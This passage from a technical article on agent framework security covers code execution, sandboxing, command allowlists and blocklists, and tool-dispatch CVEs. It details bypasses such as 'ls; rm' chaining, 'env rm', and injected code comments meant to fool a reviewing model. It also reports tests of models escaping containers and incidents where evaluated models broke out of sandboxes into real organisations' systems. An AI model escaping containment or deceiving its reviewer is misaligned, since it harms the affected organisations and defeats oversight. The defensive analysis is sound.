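4. If the Safeguard objects or the code fails, the Commander returns the problem to the Writer for another attempt.

To test whether the division of labour helped, they compared it with a single agent that both wrote the code and judged its safety, using 100 coding tasks, half safe and half unsafe. The multi-agent design raised the F1 score for identifying unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

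F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe programs that the reviewer flags. With precision *P* and recall *R*,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both measures are high. A reviewer that flagged all 100 tasks would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

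F1 treats false alarms and missed dangers alike, which is a drawback for security. A reviewer that missed ten of the 50 unsafe programs and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.89. One that caught all 50 but also flagged ten safe programs would have an F1 of 0.91. The scores are almost equal, but the first reviewer would let ten unsafe programs run, while the second would only waste some time. An improvement in F1 therefore doesn't show how many more unsafe programs the Safeguard stopped.

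The even split between safe and unsafe tasks also makes reviewing look easier than it would be in use. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of unsafe programs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On the 100 tasks, its precision would be 0.9. If only ten programs in every thousand were unsafe, it would catch nine and raise 99 false alarms. With eleven false alarms for every real one, developers might well start ignoring all of them.

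The experiment supports separating the author of the code from its reviewer, which is different from separating proposal from execution. Wu and colleagues credit the isolation of each agent's memory with preventing "shortcuts and hallucinations". This is plausible because a model that has just written some code still has its reasoning in context, while a separate reviewer can start with only the code. A developer could get the same benefit in a one-agent framework by having middleware send each call to another model for review. The smaller gain with GPT-4 also suggests that a more capable model benefits less from the division, although two models from 2023 are weak evidence for a trend.

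Wu and colleagues called the Safeguard a "virtual adversarial checker", but they didn't test it against deliberate attackers. The unsafe tasks were fixed in advance, whereas an attacker could adapt. An attacker who controlled the Writer's output could use code comments to tell the Safeguard that a security team had already approved the code. The retry loop might also help such an attacker, because the objections that help the Writer correct its mistakes could also help the attacker find a version that the Safeguard will accept.

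### Newer reviewers of tool calls

More recent work uses attacks to test models that review tool calls. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to check each action before it runs. Their training data pairs safe and unsafe histories that have the same context but differ in the action at the risky step. Because both histories in a pair cover the same topic, the guard can't tell them apart by treating certain topics as suspicious and has to judge the action itself.

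They tested the guard on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks of attacks on agents that use tools. It reduced the mean rate of successful attacks by 77.3% relative to agents with no guard, and lowered mean utility, a measure of how well the agents did their legitimate tasks, by only 2.8 points. This is much better evidence for model reviewers than the Safeguard experiment, because it measures successful attacks instead of labels on a fixed set of programs. The loss of utility is also small enough that many developers would accept it.

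Even with that reduction, many attacks still succeed. If 40% succeeded without the guard, for instance, about 9% would succeed with it. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have roughly a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The guard is worth having in front of a tool that can do moderate damage, but a tool with access to a company's bank account should have other protections too.

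Giving the reviewer more elaborate reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *ToolSafe* (2026) compares TS-Guard, a model trained to judge tool calls, with guardrail agents, which work through checklists before deciding. One of those agents, AGrail, was substantially worse at detecting unsafe calls and took about eight times as long per check. The comparison somewhat favours TS-Guard because the test was general, while developers typically build guardrail agents for particular settings, such as health records or operating systems. The delay matters in any setting, though, because an agent that makes 30 tool calls has to wait for 30 checks.

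A model can also help write a check without making every decision. *guardscope* (2026) describes two systems that move toward this. GuardAgent turns a safety request into code that checks another agent's actions, and ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and compares sequences of actions with them. If developers finalize such rules before an agent reads any outside text, an attacker can't rewrite them through a web page but can still look for actions they don't cover.

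### Running tools in one agent

Since a second agent doesn't supply a check, the practical advantages of a single agent count for a good deal. The code is shorter, and the developer lists each tool once:

```python
agent = AssistantAgent(
    name="assistant",
    model_client=model_client,
    tools=[web_search],
)
```

This removes the errors that speaking order and mismatched registrations caused in AutoGen 0.2. It mainly improves reliability, but it also helps security, because a check is easier to place and test when each call follows a single known path.

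AutoGen's newer interface also fixes a weakness in 0.2's error reporting. In Microsoft's web search example, the result includes an `is_error` field, so the application can recognise a failure without interpreting the result's wording. By default, the agent performs at most one round of tool calls and then returns the output as its final response. Hostile instructions in a web page therefore don't reach the agent's model during that run unless the developer has allowed more rounds or asked the model to summarise the result. They may still reach other agents in the same conversation afterwards.

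The strongest argument for the newer design is that developers can attach a check to the tool itself. In AutoGen 0.2, a developer who writes a check into one executor has to remember to add it to any other executor that gets the same function. AG2's *Tool middleware* recommends attaching checks to sensitive tools so that they are "hard to forget at agent setup". A library can then distribute a refund tool with limits that apply to every agent using it. Agent Framework similarly lets a developer mark a function as requiring approval, and the agent then returns a request for permission instead of running it.

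Checks on individual tools can fail when a limit is meant to cover several tools together. Suppose a developer wants to allow three web requests in total and attaches one counter to both a search tool and a fetch tool. AG2 copies a tool when it registers it, including any middleware written as a class, so each tool gets its own counter and the agent can make six requests. A developer who tested each tool separately would miss the fault, because each limit works on its own. Middleware written as a plain function isn't copied, so the same limit could work in one style and fail in the other. AG2's solution is to keep the count in `context.dependencies`, which all the tools share.

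A separate executor provides more protection when it runs as a different process with its own credentials. A company could put its refund function on an MCP server it controls, keep the payment key there, and have the server check each amount against the order. The application would hold only a token for calling the server. If an attacker made the model write code that ran inside the application and skipped its middleware, that code would still have to pass the server's check to issue a refund. AutoGen 0.2's two agents don't offer this protection when they share a program, because code running in that program could read the payment key and bypass the executor.

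## Running model-written code and shell commands

A developer can read a prewritten function, such as one that issues refunds, and work out in advance the worst that a call could do. This isn't possible when a model writes a new program for each task, because the model chooses the instructions as well as the inputs. The program can do whatever its environment allows, so the developer has to control which files, network addresses and keys it can reach.

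Models don't reliably refuse to run dangerous code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, including one on RedCode, a benchmark with more than 4,000 risky test cases. In that benchmark, agents built on 19 models rejected risky operating-system commands more readily than subtly buggy code. Problems can also arise without an attacker. Another paper in the survey found that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. On a developer's own laptop, an unrequested cleanup could easily delete the wrong folder.

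### From a message to a running program

In AutoGen 0.2, a model can get code to run without making a tool call. It only has to put a code block in an ordinary message. AutoGen's tutorial chapter on code executors explains what happens next:

1. The user proxy receives the message. If no person steps in and the message contains no tool calls, the proxy searches the text for code blocks.
2. It writes each block to a file in a working directory.
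3. It starts a new process to run the file, either directly on the same machine or in a Docker container.
4. It collects whatever the program printed and sends this back with an exit code, which is 0 if the program succeeded.
5. The assistant's model reads the output and writes an answer or more code.

The search in step 1 is a simple text match. The pattern in Microsoft's *Code Execution*, an example for a later version of AutoGen, matches three backticks, an optional language name, a line break, and everything up to the next three backticks. AG2's *code utils* documents `extract_code`, a function for the original design that does the same and returns each block with its language.

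In one of the tutorial's examples, the user asks for a chart of Tesla's and Meta's share prices. The model replies with a shell command that installs three Python packages it has chosen, and a script that downloads the prices and draws the chart. The executor runs them in order. Its output lists folders in a developer's home directory because it ran both directly on that person's computer.

A text match can't distinguish code meant to be run from code meant to be displayed. AutoGen's default instructions for the assistant therefore tell the model to use code blocks only for code the user is supposed to execute. If the model didn't follow this instruction and put a destructive command in a code block as an example of what to avoid, the executor would run it. The executor also runs code that doesn't come from a model. In the tutorial's first example, it runs a scatter plot script from a message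 the developer typed.

The executor may also look for code beyond the latest message. According to AG2's *agentchat.conversable_agent*, the default setting for `last_n_messages` makes an agent search every message received since it last spoke. That is normally one message in a two-agent chat, but in a group chat it could be several, from agents given no indication that their output would be executed.

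### What `use_docker` changes

Docker runs programs in containers, which have their own view of the file system, the network and the other programs on the machine. Before version 0.2.8, AutoGen ran model-written code outside any container unless the developer asked for one. Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024) acknowledged that new users could easily overlook the risk, since `UserProxyAgent` enables code execution by default.

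Version 0.2.8 reversed this. Its release notes, copied in NewReleases' *pypi pyautogen 0.2.8*, list "use_docker defaults to True" as a breaking change, announced in an earlier release. A further release turned off code execution by default for `ConversableAgent`, the more general class. AG2 Classic still uses Docker by default.

If Docker isn't running, AutoGen raises an error instead of running the code on the host machine. That is safer, but the error gives a developer in a hurry a reason to set `use_docker=False`. An environment variable, `AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER`, can turn Docker off for every agent at once. AG2's condition for running without Docker is that "the code must be trusted", which is hard to satisfy when a model has just written the code. On Windows, `execute_code` doesn't enforce its time limit when Docker is off, so a program stuck in a loop could run indefinitely.

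Generated code can affect the host even when it runs in Docker. AutoGen mounts the working directory in the container, so the container and the host share it. The container reads the script from this directory and saves the chart there. If a developer sets `work_dir` to a project folder, generated code can edit the project's source files, and the edited code will run on the host the next time the developer starts the project. An empty folder would be a better choice.

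Another weakness affects applications that already run in Docker. AutoGen doesn't start a second container for them, so the generated code runs alongside the framework. The existing container gives the host some protection but doesn't protect the application from that code. For example, the code in AutoGen's tutorial reads the OpenAI API key from an environment variable, which a program running beside the framework could normally read too.

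Strands Agents' *Sandbox*, the documentation for another agent framework, distinguishes between putting the whole agent in a sandbox and keeping the agent outside while sending in only its commands and file operations. Strands supports the second arrangement, which protects keys better because the part of the program that contacts the model never shares an environment with generated code.

### Does controlling the tools control the actions?

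With some tools, developers can control an agent's actions by choosing which tools to give it. Microsoft's tutorial is badly wrong about other tools when it tells developers that by making this choice, "you can control what actions an agent can perform."

The tutorial's calculator function can only add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers, or return an error. The answer may be wrong, as it was in the tutorial, but no arguments the model passes can make the function delete a file.

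Registering a shell tool adds one entry to the list of tools but lets the model request thousands of different actions. AG2's `run_shell_command`, for example, takes a single string, and without restrictions that string can start any program on the machine. A Python tool like the notebook's `exec_python` has the same problem, as does a calculator tool that passes its argument to `eval`.

Harmless tools can also become dangerous in combination. The model in the tutorial passed the calculator's earlier results into later calls. Chaining calls is much of what makes tools useful, but it also means that an agent that can read files and send messages can send a private file to a stranger. A developer who reviewed each function separately would have found nothing wrong with either. Reviewing every combination isn't practical, because ten tools allow 100,000 sequences of five calls, even before considering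 the arguments.

AG2's guide to the shell tool in AG2 Classic recommends an allowlist containing `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `pytest` and `python`, and a denylist that includes `rm`, which deletes files. But an agent can still delete files by running Python code, because the allowlist permits `python`. Even without `python`, the agent could use `pytest`, which runs the Python code in test files. The guide encourages developers to pair the shell with `apply_patch`, which creates files, so the agent could write a test containing any Python code and then run it.

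Microsoft's claim is therefore reasonable only if the tools have narrow effects and the developer considers where each tool's output can go next. For example, a file reader is much safer to combine with a tool that can message only the user who started the conversation than with one that can message any address.

### Processes, containers, virtual machines and hosted services

If an agent needs to run arbitrary code, the developer has to decide how strictly to isolate that code from everything else. The main options differ in what they leave exposed.

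| Where the code runs | What separates it from the host | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Its own memory | The user's files, the network and usually the application's environment variables |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and the network | The host's kernel, shared folders and anything inside the container |
| Virtual machine | Its own operating system and kernel | The software that runs the virtual machine, shared folders and anything inside it |
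| Hosted service | Another company's machines | Data and keys sent to the service, and any network the sandbox can reach |

Running code in a separate process lets the agent continue if the code crashes, and lets the framework stop the code after a time limit. But the process normally has the same permissions as the application that started it, so running code this way offers almost no protection against a harmful program.

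Containers are an improvement, but every container on a machine shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to hardware and files. A flaw in the kernel or in the software that starts containers can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a layer called a hypervisor separates it from the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises using a hypervisor as a bare minimum, with containers inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

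Containers used to have a strong speed advantage over virtual machines, but the gap has narrowed. AG2's *Code Execution* describes a hosted service called boxd that gives each sandbox a small virtual machine and starts one in about a second. AG2 1.0 also supports the hosted services E2B, Tenki and Daytona. AG2 credits Daytona with the "strongest isolation" but gives no test results, so developers should treat this as a recommendation and check how the service separates its customers.

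If a developer puts a customer database and its password in a container, generated code can read both without escaping. Moving them to a virtual machine or a hosted service wouldn't change this. AG2's Docker environment disables the network by default, which stops the code from sending data out directly. However, the program's printed output still goes back to the model, and the agent may have another tool that can send it elsewhere. A developer can avoid much of this risk by leaving out data and credentials the task doesn't need.

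AG2's other Docker defaults sensibly limit memory to 512 megabytes and delete the container when it stops. But the code runs as the image's default user, and AG2 recommends using the low-privilege user `nobody` instead if the image has one.

Developers also have to decide who shares a sandbox. In AG2 1.0, every call through the same environment object runs in the same container, where files and installed packages persist, so an agent can build on its earlier work. But two agents that share a code tool also share its files, and an application that used one environment for all its customers would let code written for one customer read files left by another. Creating an environment for each conversation or request avoids this but requires starting more sandboxes.

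Some researchers are trying to make damage reversible. Rashidi describes systems that take snapshots of a sandbox and restore them after a bad action, and one of these, DeltaBox, does so in under ten milliseconds. Snapshots would be very useful when a coding agent deletes the wrong files, but they can't undo a leak once a program has sent a password to someone.

### AG2's shell tool

AG2 1.0's `SandboxShellTool` separates two decisions that developers often confuse. According to AG2's *Sandbox Shell Tool*, the environment determines where a command runs, while the tool's policy determines which commands the agent may run. A developer can combine any environment with any policy:

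```python
shop_folder = LocalEnvironment("/srv/shop")
shell = SandboxShellTool(
    shop_folder,
    allowed=["git", "python"],
    blocked=["rm", "curl"],
    ignore=["**/.env"],
)
```

Here the commands run on the developer's machine. `allowed` lists the prefixes a command may start with, `blocked` lists forbidden prefixes, and `ignore` lists files that commands may not reference.

The example, shortened from one in AG2's documentation, is less strict than it looks. Every command has to start with `git` or `python`, so the blocklist adds nothing, because `rm` and `curl` would already fail the first check. A Python script can still delete files or download a web page without using either program. It can also open `.env`, which often contains passwords, because `ignore` only checks the paths written in the command itself. These filters would stop some accidents, but anyone who could choose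 the Python code could get around all of them.

#### Why the local environment isn't a sandbox

If a developer writes `SandboxShellTool()` with no arguments, AG2 uses a `LocalEnvironment` with a temporary directory and no command filter. The tool's name is misleading in this case, because commands start in the temporary directory but can refer to files anywhere else on the machine. AG2 warns that a local environment gives the agent "direct access to your filesystem" and recommends Docker or a hosted service for real isolation. It also stops each command after 60 seconds by default, but a command can delete a folder well within that limit.

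AG2 made a better choice for `SandboxCodeTool`, which runs programs in Python and other languages. It has no default environment, so the developer has to choose one. Requiring the same choice for shell commands would make the first example in the documentation slightly longer, but it would prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

AG2 Classic's guide describes the shell tool's workspace directory as "chroot-like", after a Unix feature that changes which directory a process treats as the top of the file system. The kernel applies `chroot` whenever the process opens a file, whereas AG2 Classic checks the paths in a command before running it. If the command starts a Python script, the script can construct other paths that AG2 Classic does not check.

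#### Restricted mode

A shell does more than start programs. It interprets the text it receives, replacing variables with their values and patterns such as `*.py` with lists of files, and it can run several commands from one line. This makes filtering difficult. A filter that allowed anything beginning with `ls` would accept

```
ls; rm notes.txt
```

and the shell would list the directory, then delete the file.

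Setting `allowed`, `blocked`, `ignore` or `readonly` switches AG2's tool to restricted mode, which avoids this problem. AG2 splits the command into words using the shell's quoting rules, checks that list, and passes the same list directly to the program without starting a shell. The command above fails because it contains an unquoted semicolon. If the model writes `cat $FILE`, the program receives the literal text `$FILE`, so the variable can't turn into a forbidden path after the check.

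Security researchers call this gap between checking and using something "time of check to time of use". Removing the shell is a good solution because AG2's checks no longer have to account for how a shell will interpret the text. It also makes the tool less convenient, because pipes, which feed one program's output into another, don't work, and `ls *.py` looks for a file literally called `*.py`. AG2 suggests using `grep` with its own option for selecting files instead.

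The fix applies only before the program starts. If an allowed program then opens other files or starts other programs, AG2 cannot check those actions.

#### The read-only list

`readonly=True` limits the agent to a short list of programs, including `cat`, `head`, `ls`, `grep` and `diff`. AG2 chose programs that have no option for writing a file or running another program. This rules out `find`, which can run a command on every file it finds, and `git`, because `git diff` can write its output to a file. A repository's configuration can also name programs for `git` to run, so a `git` command that looks harmless might run unexpected programs in a repository that somebody else prepared.

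Developers can restore these programs through `allowed`, which replaces the built-in list. AG2's example for a read-only agent allows `git log` and `git diff`, even though the same page gives `git diff --output` as a way to write files. AG2 says developers are responsible for the consequences of replacing the list, but `readonly=True` then no longer guarantees read-only access. For example, an agent with both `readonly=True` and `allowed=["python"]` could write any content to files.

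Read-only access can also be harmful on a local machine. Running `cat` on a private key copies the key into the model's input. The documentation describes no rule that restricts `cat` to the project directory, so a developer would need `ignore` patterns for sensitive files or, preferably, a container without those files.

Even so, AG2's read-only mode is much better than a restriction stated only in a tool's description. Strands shows developers how to replace its shell tool with what it calls a stricter variant, described as "Run read-only shell commands. Do not modify files." A model will probably follow that description most of the time, but the replacement still runs any command it receives.

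#### Why blocklists fail

AG2's blocklist catches some simple evasions, such as adding a path to a program's name. With `blocked=["rm"]`, it blocks both `rm` and `/bin/rm` because it ignores the path when comparing names. But an allowed program can still start a blocked one. For example, `env` runs a command with modified environment variables. If the model requests `env rm notes.txt`, AG2 checks only the name `env`, and `env` then starts `rm` without another check. The documentation warns about this and advises developers to use an allowlist or an isolated environment when they need a firm security boundary.

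Adding `env` to the blocklist would help only until the model found another route. Many commands have overlapping abilities, and *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) measures how often blocklists overlook this. Suppose a list *L* blocks certain commands. Let *O*(*L*) be the set of operations those commands perform, such as reading a file, and *O*(*c*) the operations that another command *c* performs. If the list doesn't block *c*, then *c* is a bypass whenever

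*O*(*L*) ∩ *O*(*c*) ≠ ∅,

that is, whenever the two sets have an operation in common. A list that stops `cat` from reading a file of passwords may still allow `cp`, which can copy the contents somewhere else.

The researchers built ShellSieve to find such commands. A language model suggests what a command might be able to do, and the system runs the command in a sandbox to check. Rashidi reports that they tested 1,709 blocklists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

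These figures don't measure the share of agents that attackers could take over, since some of the lists may belong to abandoned projects and others may sit in front of a container that would limit the damage. But ShellSieve confirms the bypasses by running the commands, and even the lowest figure is far too high for a blocklist to be an agent's main protection. A blocklist can still be worth having to catch ordinary mistakes. AG2 Classic, for example, has patterns that block commands to delete the root of the file system.

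An allowlist is stronger than a blocklist because a command the developer forgot stays blocked, but its protection depends on what the allowed programs can do. It also applies only to the tool it belongs to. AG2 lets a shell tool and a code tool share one environment, such as a container, so an agent with a read-only shell could still write files by running Python through the code tool.

### When sandboxes fail

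Rashidi checked several flaws in widely used software against the US government's vulnerability database. One, in the container software runc, allowed a specially prepared container to reach the host's files. Two others affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In certain versions, opening an untrusted project could run the project's code or leak the user's keys before the user agreed to trust it. Developers have fixed these three flaws, but users who don't update remain exposed.

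Coding agents were also targets at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays researchers for finding new flaws. Entrants had to cross a security boundary through ordinary use of the product; persuading a model to write something forbidden didn't count. They demonstrated flaws in all three targets: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The results are good evidence that isolation in popular products still has holes, but they don't show how often criminals find them.

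Models can now exploit many such holes. Marchand and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, built 18 tests in which a model had to escape from a container and read a file on the host machine. For safety, each test ran inside a virtual machine. Each container had a known weakness, such as a careless setting or an outdated kernel. The strongest models usually succeeded on the easier tests. At the middle level of difficulty, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. Neither succeeded at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

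Within months, Claude Mythos Preview solved every test at least once in five attempts. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the newer model had 40 times as many tokens to work with, and a model that succeeds in 40% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five. But the scoring alone can't explain its success on tests that no earlier model had solved.

The researchers had added the weaknesses themselves, told the models to escape and left out any monitoring, so their results don't show that models can break out of a carefully configured, fully updated container. But the tests do indicate that configuration mistakes matter much more than they once did, and the easiest ones used mistakes common in development tools. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

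In two sets of real incidents in 2026, models reached the internet from environments that were supposed to keep them off it. Anthropic reported the first set in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models did not have to break out, because an evaluation partner's environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet connection and had asked them to break into fictional targets. In six runs, they broke into the systems of three real organisations instead.

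Anthropic found these six in a review of 141,006 runs, so they were rare. The delay in finding them is more worrying, since the earliest dated from April and Anthropic started the review only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. A simple test of internet access before the evaluations began would probably have revealed the mistake. Telling the models they were offline did not disconnect them, and it made them more likely to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

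According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models ran in sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could reach an internal service for installing software packages, which was connected to the internet. The models found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to get online, eventually breaking into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also used the service to exchange messages, although many of them were supposed to be working separately.

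Models first got online through the service in May. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July after an outage, before understanding the full extent of the problem, and models regained access the day the work finished. The company has since begun moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls intended to keep working even if one service fails. The network controls address the main weakness in the original design, in which a single program separated the sandboxes from the internet.

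Both companies were testing how well models could attack computer systems, and both had removed safeguards that are included in the versions customers use. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation, so an ordinary customer service agent is very unlikely to behave this way on its own. But a sandbox has to contain the model even when it behaves at its worst, including when an attacker has influenced it.

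OpenAI's experience is relevant to much smaller applications because generated code often needs to install software. AutoGen's share-price example would fail in AG2's default container, which has no network access. The obvious fix is to turn the network on, but a developer could instead build the three packages into the container image and have a fixed function outside the container download the prices and pass them in as a file. The model's code could then draw the chart without a network connection.

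## Checks the executor must make before it runs a call

Before an executor runs a call, it must do more than match the name to a function and parse the arguments. It must also check that someone meant the function to be a tool, that the application offered it for this request, that this sender may use it, and that the arguments are safe for what the function does with them. Without these further checks, it will run almost anything a model requests.

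Frameworks have got all four of these checks wrong. Since May 2025, researchers have disclosed about a dozen such flaws, most of which are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. An attacker would usually exploit them by planting text for a model to read, but some can be exploited without a model.

### Was the function meant to be a tool?

Semantic Kernel, which Microsoft later merged with AutoGen to make Agent Framework, has a plugin called `SessionsPythonPlugin` that runs model-written Python in a hosted sandbox. Code in the sandbox can't touch the machine where the agent runs, so the plugin includes helper functions that run on that machine and copy files in and out of the sandbox.

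In the .NET version, the download helper `DownloadFileAsync` had the attribute `[KernelFunction]`, which tells the framework to offer a function to the model. Microsoft, which disclosed the flaw as CVE-2026-25592, says the attribute was an accident. The attribute let the model set `localFilePath`, the parameter that decides where the file is saved on the agent's machine, and the helper didn't check the path. Although the sandbox worked as designed, an attacker who could influence the model could have it write a program inside the sandbox, then copy that program to the folder whose contents Windows runs when the user next signs in.

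In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload helper accepted any local path, so a model could copy a private key from the agent's machine into the sandbox.

Careful checks by the dispatcher wouldn't have stopped the download, because the function was on the list of tools, the model had its schema, and the path was a valid string. The function should never have been on that list, so the most important part of the repair was to remove the attribute that put it there. After that, the model could no longer call the function, but developers' own code still could.

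The maintainers also added a path check that resolves the full path before comparing it with a list of permitted directories, because a path can begin in a permitted folder and then lead outside it. For teams that couldn't upgrade immediately, the project's advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), suggested making the same comparison in a function invocation filter, Semantic Kernel's equivalent of middleware.

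Developers can easily add a single attribute above a function, and reviewers can easily miss it. AutoGen 0.2 made this accident less likely because exposing a function to a model took a separate line of code and a description. In any framework, an automated test can compare the names of all the tools a model receives with a list that a person has reviewed. Such a test would have flagged `DownloadFileAsync` as soon as someone added the plugin. The test should also run after every upgrade, since the extra tool in this case came from the framework, not the application.

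### Was it offered for this request?

Few developers want every tool available in every conversation. A shop might offer `find_product` to anyone who opens its chat window, but `issue_refund` only to signed-in customers. The shop would naturally send the model a different list of schemas in each case, which determines only what the model reads. Separate code in the executor determines which functions a call can run.

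Let *O* be the set of tools the application offered for a request, and *R* the set of functions the executor can reach by name. The offered list restricts the agent only if

*R* ⊆ *O*,

that is, if the executor can reach nothing outside the list. In two frameworks, it could reach a great deal more.

#### Spring AI

HeroDevs' *CVE-2026-59318* reproduces the lookup code from the `DefaultToolCallingManager` in Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications. The manager first searched the request's own list for the name in the tool call. If the name wasn't there, the manager looked it up through a resolver that covered every tool registered anywhere in the application. It then ran whatever the resolver returned, using the model's arguments.

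In the shop, an anonymous visitor who persuaded the model to write a call to `issue_refund` could have reached the refund function. The model didn't need the schema, because text in the conversation could supply the name and the arguments. This would have worked only if the visitor knew or guessed the name and the developer had registered the tool with the whole application, because a tool created inside one request was not reachable from another.

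According to Spring's advisory, *DefaultToolCallingManager Global Resolver Fallback Allows Unadvertised Tool Dispatch via Prompt Injection* (2026), the request's list of tools is "advertised to the model as a boundary but is not fully enforced". Spring rates the flaw as medium severity, which seems fair for an application whose tools only look things up, but too low for one that also has administrative tools.

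Developers relied on this boundary when they followed the recommendation in Spring's *ChatModel Tool Calling* to add destructive tools to individual requests instead of making them defaults. That is still good advice, but in the affected versions it didn't keep a registered tool out of other requests.

According to Spring's documentation, developers could list tools by name before version 2.0 and let the resolver find the functions. This lookup is harmless when a developer wrote the name, but the manager also used it for names that a model wrote, and an attacker can influence those names.

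*Spring AI 2.0.1 Available Now* (Tzolov, 2026) describes a new setting that lets developers choose whether a call to an unknown tool name fails immediately or falls back. The announcement doesn't give the default, so developers should set it to fail, then test it by requesting a tool that exists elsewhere in the application.

#### PraisonAI

PraisonAI, a Python framework for teams of agents, had a much wider fallback. According to GitHub's *GHSA-GMJG-HV98-QGGQ* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-44339, the executor looked for a name in four places:

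1. the agent's declared tools
2. a shared registry of tools
3. the functions in the framework's own module
4. the functions in the application's main program

Nobody had registered the functions in the last two places as tools, so PraisonAI failed the first check as well as the second. Any helper in the main program, such as one that deletes a user's account, would run if the model happened to output its name.

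PraisonAI had a permission check that used a list of allowed names. By default the list was `None`, which the code treated as permission for every name. In the project's own tests, an undeclared tool passed the check. A developer who had declared three tools would reasonably have expected the default to allow only those three.

The person who reported the flaw gave an agent an empty list of tools and requested a function that existed only in the main program, and the executor ran it. The test shows that nothing in dispatch would have stopped the call. It doesn't show how easily an attacker could make a model write the function's name, because it called the executor directly and replaced the approval system with a stand-in that approved everything.

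AutoGen 0.2 is far safer because it has no such fallback, but it still doesn't fully satisfy the condition. If a sales agent and a cancellation agent share an executor, *R* contains both agents' tools. The remedy in every framework is to search only the current request's list.

### May this sender invoke it?

A call can name the right tool but come from the wrong source. Langroid, another Python framework for multi-agent programs, gives developers two settings for each tool: `use` gives the agent's model instructions for writing the call, and `handle` lets the agent run calls it receives. Setting `use=False, handle=True` suits an agent that runs calls written by others, as AutoGen's user proxy does.

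Langroid's dispatch code never checked whether a message came from a user or a model, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2579* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-54771. A user could type a tool call into the chat window as JSON, and the agent would run it. Depending on the application's tools, that might let a stranger read files or query a database.

The model's training and instructions made no difference because the model was not involved. Langroid had a function, `has_tool_message_attempt`, that distinguished the model's tool calls from a user's. In the published test, it returned false for the user's message, but the dispatch code still parsed the message and ran the tool.

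The sender check belongs at the point where the tool runs, as a similar flaw in another framework shows. OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* describes how a remote client could send a server a conversation containing a forged tool call, which the server then ran with the client's arguments. Some developers had put their safeguards around the request to the model, which the forged call skipped. Tools that required approval did not run automatically, because their safeguard was attached to the tool.

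The executor must check how each call arrived. A call in the model provider's response came from the model, but a call in a conversation uploaded by a client came from the client, even if the client labelled it as the assistant's message.

The executor must also identify the user the agent is working for, and it should get this identity from the login session. Spring AI's "tool context" is a good place for it because data stored there, such as a customer's identity, reaches the function without going through the model. If `customer_id` were an ordinary argument, anyone who could influence the model could make it supply another customer's ID.

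#### AutoGen Studio

AutoGen Studio is a graphical interface for trying out AutoGen agents. Microsoft (2026) described an attack on it called AutoJack, in which a web page could start a program on a developer's computer as soon as it opened in a browser that an agent controlled on the same machine.

The weak point was a connection that Studio used to start MCP servers. It read a command from the connection's address and ran that command under the developer's account, without checking that the program was an MCP server. Two other controls should have kept strangers from using it:

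- Studio accepted connections only if they appeared to come from a page on the same machine.
- Studio had a login system, but its authentication code skipped MCP connections on the assumption that the MCP code would check them. The MCP code didn't, so turning on logins made no difference.

In the demonstration, a user asked an agent to summarise a web page. The agent's browser opened the page, a script on the page connected to Studio, and Studio opened the Windows calculator. Loading the page was enough to trigger this, so the model never had to write a malicious tool call. Microsoft calls the agent a confused deputy, meaning a component that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. Microsoft reported no real attacks.

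Microsoft's account of the first control is incomplete. A browser normally sends the address of the page that opened a connection, and Microsoft relies on this to explain why the control stops a malicious page in a person's own browser. It doesn't explain why an agent's browser would send anything different. The control is weak in any case, because a program other than a browser can send any address, and many agents can run such programs.

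In the repaired version, Studio stores the command on the server under a random session ID and refuses connections with an unknown ID. MCP connections also go through the normal login system, but developers still need to turn that system on, because the `none` mode provides no protection. Microsoft also recommends a list of programs that may run as MCP servers, but the changes it describes don't include one.

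### Are the arguments safe for what the function does?

A tool schema describes the shape of an argument. If a hotel search takes a `city` of type string, then "Paris" is valid, and so is a line of Python code. Both are harmless if the function only compares the string with the cities in its records. If the function evaluates the string as code, the Python code could take over the machine. Schema validation treats the two functions identically because the schema doesn't describe what a function does with the string.

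The executor still has to check that a call's arguments match the tool's schema. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes a model's arguments conform to the schema, but Spring AI 2.0.1 turned it off by default. According to Tzolov, any tool with an optional parameter failed when strict mode was on. Strict mode also couldn't have helped against the forged calls, because no model wrote them.

#### A hotel search that evaluated its filter

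Microsoft built a hotel search agent to demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in the Python version of Semantic Kernel. The agent kept its hotels in an in-memory vector store, a searchable collection held in the program's memory. To narrow a search by city, the store wrote a short piece of Python containing the city's name:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

It then passed this text to `eval`, which runs it. A search for hotels in L'Aquila would have failed with an error, because Python would have taken the apostrophe as the end of the name. An attacker could put code after the apostrophe, and `eval` would run it.

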